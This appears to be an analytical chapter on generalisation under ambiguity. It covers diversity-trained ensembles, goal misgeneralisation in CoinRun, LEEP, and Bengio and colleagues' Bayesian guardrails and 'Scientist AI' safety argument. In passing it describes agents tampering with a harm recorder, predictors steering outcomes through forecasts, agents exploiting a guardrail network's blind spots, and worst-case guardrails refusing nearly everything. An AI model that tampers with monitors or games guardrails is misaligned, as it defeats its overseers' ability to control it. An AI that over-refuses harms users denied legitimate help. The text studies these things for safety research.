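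| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Perpendicular gradients only, 1,024 networks | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| All three terms, 8 networks | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| All three terms, then fine-tuning, 8 networks | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Training on data from each test condition | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

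Fine-tuning here means dropping the two penalties and training each network further on only the image regions it is most sensitive to. After fine-tuning, eight networks together came close to the best achievable accuracy on all four tests. Averaging their predictions did not work at all, so someone has to choose among them.

The second test used microscope images of tissue, which a network must classify as tumour or normal. The training and test images came from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept an existing network fixed and retrained only its final layer. With ordinary training, the resulting classifier was right on 68.4% of the test images. The best of 12 varied classifiers was right on 81.6%, and fine-tuning and combining the best ones raised this to 82.5%. The fixed network had evidently learned useful features that its original final layer did not use. A different method,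 Noisy Student, had reached 86.7% on the same test.

These figures assume that the best classifier is always chosen, and the best one for one group of hospitals was usually not the best for another. But choosing takes few labels, because picking one of a dozen trained networks requires far less information than training a new one. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, a classifier's accuracy on them correlated at 0.9987 with its accuracy on the full test set. Even 100 labelled images would usually distinguish a classifier with 82% accuracy from one with 68%.

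### Disagreeing about unlabelled data

Other methods compare predictions instead of gradients. DivDis, by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. According to *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), it penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions on extra unlabelled data. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. D-BAT also trains networks to fit the same labels while disagreeing on unlabelled data.

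Suppose that in the unlabelled photographs, birds and cars each appear in nature as often as in cities. The shape then gives no information about the background, so the mutual information between a shape head and a background head is zero, the lowest possible value. If every bird is in nature and every car in a city, the two heads always agree and their mutual information is 0.69, the maximum for yes-or-no answers. The heads could lower this value only by misclassifying some familiar photographs.

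Two heads that always give opposite answers also have a mutual information of 0.69, so DivDis doesn't favour heads just because they contradict each other. An objective that directly rewards disagreement does favour contradiction, even on ordinary photographs of birds in nature. That objective works best when the competing rules conflict on most of the unlabelled inputs.

With either objective, a developer can then look for inputs on which the heads differ and ask a person to label a few. In a two-class problem, one label on a disputed photograph shows which of two heads is wrong about it. Teney and colleagues object that such methods at the time learned only two models, while their collages contain four separate signals.

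Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun, the video game where an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end learns to move right. Their system learns two hypotheses about the reward rather than two classifiers. It starts with situations from ordinary levels and their rewards, then records the first 50 time-steps of 50 new levels with the coin in random places, where it receives no reward. It uses this data to produce one reward function for reaching the end and another for reaching the coin.

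Next, the system can show a person one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis. The person picks the right one, and the agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function. Armstrong and colleagues tested the results on 50,000 levels:

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Keeps moving right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of the two learned rewards | 65.4% |
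| Maximises the reward that a person chose | 71.7% |

In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the far wall while the agent with the chosen reward went back for the coin. This change in behaviour came from a single yes-or-no judgement. The paper's title refers to solving goal misgeneralisation, but the improved agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. It also trained in levels with displaced coins, which may account for some of the gain. The algorithm that separates the hypotheses is proprietary, so outsiders can't see what it optimises or check whether it would work in a game where the right pair of hypotheses is less obvious.

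### What the unlabelled data must contain

All these methods use unlabelled examples of the unusual cases instead of labelled ones. If those examples are missing in the two-feature example, every unlabelled input has x1 = x2, so the inputs vary only along (1, 1). Teney and colleagues' third term then penalises every fitting solution except (½, ½), so it pushes the networks together while the second term pushes them apart. Training networks to disagree on unlabelled data also fails, because all the solutions that fit the training data give the same answers on these inputs.

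The successful experiments were designed to meet this condition. For the collages, Teney and colleagues used unlabelled images from both the training and the test sets, which covered every combination of the four pictures. The CoinRun system received 50 levels with the coin out of place. If the coin had been at the end of all those levels, the system would have had no observations in which the two rewards differed.

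The condition is often easy to meet when a system moves to a known setting. A hospital can supply thousands of unlabelled tissue images long before its pathologists have time to label them, and those images will contain any feature that distinguishes them from the training images. The condition is much harder to meet for rare events or for changes that haven't happened yet. The members of a random-seed ensemble, which needs no unlabelled data, might still disagree in such cases, but only if they happened to learn different rules.

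## Choosing actions when plausible solutions disagree

When the members of an ensemble disagree about a photograph, a classifier can still give the label with the highest average probability. No other label is more likely to be right, so the answer stays the same however close the alternatives are. An agent can also try again, look for more information or do nothing, and its best choice depends on how uncertain it is.

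Suppose an agent has to leave a room by one of two doors. After training, there is a 60% probability that only the left door is unlocked and a 40% probability that only the right one is. The agent gets up to 25 tries and loses one point for each failure. An agent that always tries the more likely door has a 60% chance of getting out on the first try and a 40% chance of failing all 25, so it loses 10 points on average. An agent that starts with the same door but switches after a failure always gets out within two tries and loses 0.4 points on average.

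Training may not favour the second agent. If both agents have learned which door is unlocked in every training room, their first try always succeeds there, so what they would do after a failure does not affect their reward.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. On new pictures, an agent trained with a standard algorithm either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess. The researchers compared it with one variant that guessed at random after a wrong first guess and another that tried the categories in order of confidence. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the standard agent did worst on new ones.

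### The epistemic POMDP

Reinforcement learning usually treats an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees everything about the current state that affects what happens next. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), some of the state is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training turns an MDP into a POMDP, because the agent doesn't know which of the environments consistent with its training it is in. They call the result an epistemic POMDP.

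To build the imagined game, a designer starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it on the training levels. Each episode begins with a random draw of one environment from the posterior, and the agent must act without knowing which one was drawn. If the prior is right, a policy's average reward in this game equals its expected reward in the real environment, given the training evidence.

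The best policy in such a game generally needs memory, because a failed try is evidence about which world the agent is in. Without memory, the agent can't tell a second try from a first, so it has to choose at random. For the guessing game, the best memoryless policy picks each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. The same rule applies to the doors if there is no limit on tries:

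| Policy | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Always left | Infinite, because it never succeeds in 40% of worlds |
| Left with probability 0.5 on every try | 2 |
| Left with probability 0.6 on every try | 2 |
| Left with probability 0.55 on every try (the square-root rule) | 1.98 |
| Left, then right | 1.4 |

When an agent doesn't know which world it is in, its best action can be one that would be a mistake in every possible world. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so peeking is always the worse strategy. In a new zoo, the map still shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should peek.

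An agent should go straight for the exit in a maze like those in training but may need to explore an unfamiliar one, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that add randomness without regard to the agent's uncertainty can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

### An ensemble that has to act as one

The practical method, LEEP, approximates the posterior with several policies. If there are 200 training levels, it draws 200 at random with replacement for each policy, which gives each one about 127 different levels. It trains each policy to maximize reward on its own levels, with a penalty for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the individual policies gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

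If three members choose the left door with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the right door otherwise, the highest probability for each door is 0.9. The combined policy therefore tries each door half the time, while a simple average would try the left one 63% of the time. Taking the highest probability means the policy still sometimes tries an action that only one member favours. Because a single policy has to act in whichever world turns out to be real, the penalty pulls the members together, unlike the methods that train networks to disagree.

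Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP, using four policies, on four games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm, to which they added a bonus for randomness. Over five seeds, LEEP scored higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO and varied less between seeds. When Maze had only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, which didn't happen with LEEP.

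In Maze, an ensemble without the penalty and a version of LEEP that averaged the members' probabilities both did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so LEEP's gain didn't come only from having more networks. But LEEP's policies have no memory, so they can only randomise between the doors. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude approximation of a posterior.

The test levels also came from the same source as the training levels. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level, all four policies can learn to move right, whichever levels are drawn. To deal with that kind of ambiguity, Armstrong and colleagues later asked a person to choose between two learned rewards, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for levels where the agent had high regret. Neither approach determines how an agent should act when nobody is available to ask and training included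 no informative level.

### Average risk or worst case

An agent that tries a locked door can still try the other one, but some mistakes can't be undone. When such mistakes are possible, following any one ensemble member, as LEEP can, seems much less suitable. A safety check might instead reject any action that would be dangerous under even one plausible explanation.

Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, and their descriptions take 100 and 103 bits. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior weight, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. The shorter explanation predicts no harm from a proposed action, and the longer one predicts harm with probability 0.9.

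| Rule | Estimated risk | Allowed if the limit is 5%? | Allowed if the limit is 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best explanation | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Average, (8/9) × 0 + (1/9) × 0.9 | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Worst case | 0.9 | No | No |

The single best explanation gives no sign of danger, which is why Bengio objects to systems that commit to one solution. Averaging over the explanations can already make a system quite cautious. If the action's benefit is 1, the possible harm is 5, and the probability of harm is 0.1, the expected gain is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the possible harm is 100, the expected result is a loss of 9, and the system should refuse. Someone who trusts the 8-to-1 odds and can quantify the harm doesn't need to use the worst case.

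The argument for judging actions by their worst case is that the probabilities assigned to the explanations might be wrong. But the worst case can't include every conceivable explanation, because any action leads to disaster under some far-fetched one. A workable rule has to specify which explanations are plausible enough to count.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an action by the highest estimate of harm among theories that fit the data equally well, and proves when this rule works. If one of the theories is correct and it alone predicts danger, a majority vote can miss the danger. But the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct theory's estimate.

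The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the true theory is on a countable list and has a prior weight above zero, and that no two theories on the list predict the same distribution of observations. The rule selects the theory for which posterior weight times predicted harm probability is largest, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. With enough data, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

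In the example with two explanations, the products are 0 and 0.1, so the rule gives a risk estimate of 0.9. But the result doesn't establish how much data is enough, and until there is enough, the rule can be less cautious than a plain average. If the shorter explanation predicted harm with probability 0.2, its product would be 0.18, while the longer one's would still be 0.1. The rule would then give 0.2 and the average would be 0.28, but the true risk could be 0.9.

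The last assumption also excludes the cases that matter most here, such as the shape and background rules or the two causal models of rain and umbrellas, which are indistinguishable however much data of the same kind we collect.

A second result drops both the independence assumption and the requirement that theories make different predictions. It holds because, when the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior weight doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1/9, the inverse starts at 9 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 180. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

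The rule then ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is among those kept at every step. When it is, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true risk.

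This covers permanent ties, such as the one between the theories "the variable H means that harm occurred" and "H means that someone recorded harm", which fit equally well as long as the recording system works. An agent could exploit the difference by tampering with the recorder. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the set, so the system can reject the first tampering attempt if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

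α is hard to choose because nobody knows the true theory's prior weight. If that theory takes 100 bits to describe and its prior weight is 2^−100, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 4 × 10^−32. The set could then contain a huge number of theories, and the worst case among them could rule out almost any action.

### What the experiment showed

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, each with ten yes-or-no features. A lever's average reward is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list, which is one of 1,024 possible lists. If a reward goes above a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. The agent gets up to 25 pulls and updates its beliefs about the hidden list after each one. A guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above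 a chosen limit.

Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail based on average risk prevented all explosions when the limit was low and allowed many when it was high. The guardrail based on the second result depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the average-risk guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the first result was about as conservative as the one based on the second with a low α.

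A 95% guarantee in this experiment would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the guardrail blocks almost everything at values that small. With larger values, the rule usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Limiting the risk of each action can also leave a high risk over a whole episode. With a 10% limit, even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions. At a 10% risk per pull, 25 pulls would cause at least one explosion 93% of the time.

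The experiment doesn't show an advantage for the cautious rule, but its conditions were ideal for averaging. The true list was always among the candidates, and the agent's prior matched the distribution the researchers drew it from. The cautious rule should help most when the prior is wrong, which the researchers didn't test.

### Scientist AI

In their 2025 paper on catastrophic risks, Bengio and colleagues propose using a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, as a guardrail of this kind for AI agents. It would estimate the probability of various harms from each action an agent proposed, and block the action if the risk was too high. They also want researchers to use it to generate hypotheses and to help build more advanced AI safely.

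In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the way to make AI safe is to make it honest, and that this requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor", a July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, sets out the argument in detail.

The data processing separates facts from claims. If a group writes on a web page that the Earth is flat, the processed data records that the group made this statement on a certain date. This record is true even though the statement is false. The system treats the truth of the statement as a hidden variable and has to estimate its probability from all its other information. This is meant to stop the system from simply repeating what people say.

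The paper requires the training objective to have a unique minimum, at which the system gives the Bayesian posterior probability for every question in a fixed set. This would address Bengio's criticism that maximum likelihood doesn't favour any one of the networks that fit the data equally well. With prior odds of 3 to 1 for the shape rule, the right answer for the bird in the street is 75%, and a system that followed either rule alone would have a higher loss. But the paper doesn't supply a finished algorithm that meets the requirement. Measuring the loss on the bird question requires a way to estimate the 75%, which the training photographs don't provide.

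Training must also never reward the system for the effects of its answers, a condition the paper calls consequence-invariance. The paper's example is a marker that moves left or right along a line. The chance that it moves right equals the system's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is perfectly accurate, so a system could choose its forecasts to steer the marker anywhere along the line without losing accuracy.

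A consequence-invariant system must treat mirror-image futures alike. If it forecasts 70% at position −3, it must forecast 30% at position 3. It can't steer the marker towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer towards −5 in the same way. It could still steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They require only the training process to have this symmetry, since a partly trained system will make asymmetric mistakes.

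### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Training will stop short of the exact posterior, so the safety argument has to cover imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

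R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their loss. C is the most that training can multiply that share in any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, so the theorem places no useful limit on the probability.

The proof takes only a few lines, because the theorem assumes that C exists and the paper argues informally that C and R are small. Nobody can compute either in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as showing that a dangerous system is extremely unlikely under clearly stated conditions, and one of those conditions is that C and R are small.

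The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In the 2026 paper's example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio similarly claims in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

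The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption that mistakes are independent. A single false belief, such as that gradual influence is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. If one predictor in 1,000 held that belief, the share would be at least one in 1,000. Almost all the BERT copies failed on passive sentences, which is a shared mistake of this kind that arose without any coordination. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that the rarity can disappear if the harmful errors lie along directions that many predictors share.

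Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with broad errors would have a higher loss, because training must include questions about safety. That would move the predictor into a group with a higher loss, but it would still count toward R, which is the largest share in any group.

A guardrail with an uninformative predictor could also fail without any coordination. The rule withholds an answer only if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a chosen amount. If the predictor assigns a probability of 50% to every question, the estimate never rises, so the rule withholds nothing at any positive threshold. A guardrail like this would approve every message from a chatbot. According to the appendix, starting near 50% is cautious, which is true for a fixed limit on the probability of harm but not for a limit on the increase in log-odds.

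The argument for a small C is more persuasive but still incomplete. If nothing in training rewards harmful effects, training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. Mingard and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent with random weights supports this, but it measured ordinary test answers on small problems. An accidental bias could still favour a dangerous solution. Unlike the usual counting arguments for scheming, this one counts over a stated distribution and treats the effect of training separately.

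To test the theorem, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

Even if C and R are small, the guarantee holds only relative to the Bayesian posterior, which can be wrong about a hazard that the data barely cover. The paper also has to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment, because many small permitted risks can add up. LawZero says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

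### Missing explanations, priors and excessive caution

A guardrail can only account for explanations that the system generates. If the system draws 50 explanations from the posterior, it will miss one with a weight of 1/9 only 0.3% of the time, but one with a weight of 1/1,000 about 95% of the time. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a network to search for explanations that are plausible and predict harm. Suppose the explanation with a weight of 1/1,000 predicts harm with probability 0.9 and all the others predict it with probability 0.0001. Sampling in proportion to weight times predicted harm would then produce the rare explanation about 90% of the time.

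This works only if the network can propose the true theory. Otherwise, the posterior concentrates on the proposed theories that best match the observations, and those could still be wrong about harm.

The prior causes a different problem, because the length of a description depends on the language. If another language lengthened the longer explanation from 103 bits to 113 and left the other at 100, the average risk would fall from 0.1 to about 0.0001. If it shortened the 103-bit explanation to 93 bits instead, the average would rise to 0.89. The worst-case risk stays at 0.9 throughout, as long as that explanation remains in the plausible set. Using the worst case therefore makes the estimate less sensitive to the prior, but α still determines which explanations are in the set, and a safe value for α depends on the prior.

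The worst-case rule may make the system refuse too often. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible theories and 1,000 possible actions, and each action is harmful under exactly one theory. The average risk of each action is 0.1%, but the rule forbids them all. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, which would rule out theories under which those actions are harmful. Unlike minimax regret, the rule also does not account for what the system gives up by refusing. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the safe default, and says that cases where refusal is itself risky need a separate analysis. A guardrail that blocked an urgent medical warning would be one such case.

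Sampling the posterior faithfully takes a great deal of computation even for one small image classifier, and a guardrail would also have to search for alarming explanations before every action. Bengio and colleagues propose training a network in advance to do both jobs quickly. They list that network's errors as an open problem, because an agent could learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, much as language models learn to exploit reward models. The predictor in the 2026 paper also isn't meant to start from an existing language model, so its developers would have to pay for a large training run while other companies' systems kept improving.

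### Would a large ensemble do as well?

A developer could skip Bayesian inference, train 100 networks with different random seeds, and block any action that at least one of them classifies as dangerous. This is much simpler, and ensembles have often matched or beaten more elaborate approximations of the posterior. LEEP itself uses a small ensemble in place of a posterior.

The main argument for the Bayesian approach is that an ensemble contains only the solutions that training happens to find. If one run in 1,000 learns the rule that predicts harm, an ensemble of 100 networks will miss it about 90% of the time, no matter how plausible a person would consider the rule. A shared bias can also lead all the networks to make the same mistake. In a Bayesian system, anyone who thinks of a neglected explanation can add it and calculate how much weight it should get.

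A defender of ensembles can answer that the Bayesian system will also be a trained network in practice. Its optimiser has its own biases, so it may fail to propose the same explanations that the ensemble fails to learn. To guard against this, the 2026 paper requires the system to state its explanations in words that people can check, and uses an objective that penalises any departure from the posterior. But the paper acknowledges that a network may hold knowledge that it can't put into words.

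The benefit over an ensemble therefore depends on how closely the trained predictor matches the posterior on questions that the data leave open. Developers could check this by training several such predictors with different seeds and querying each about the bird in the street. If the method works, they should all give about the same probability, close to the one the prior implies.
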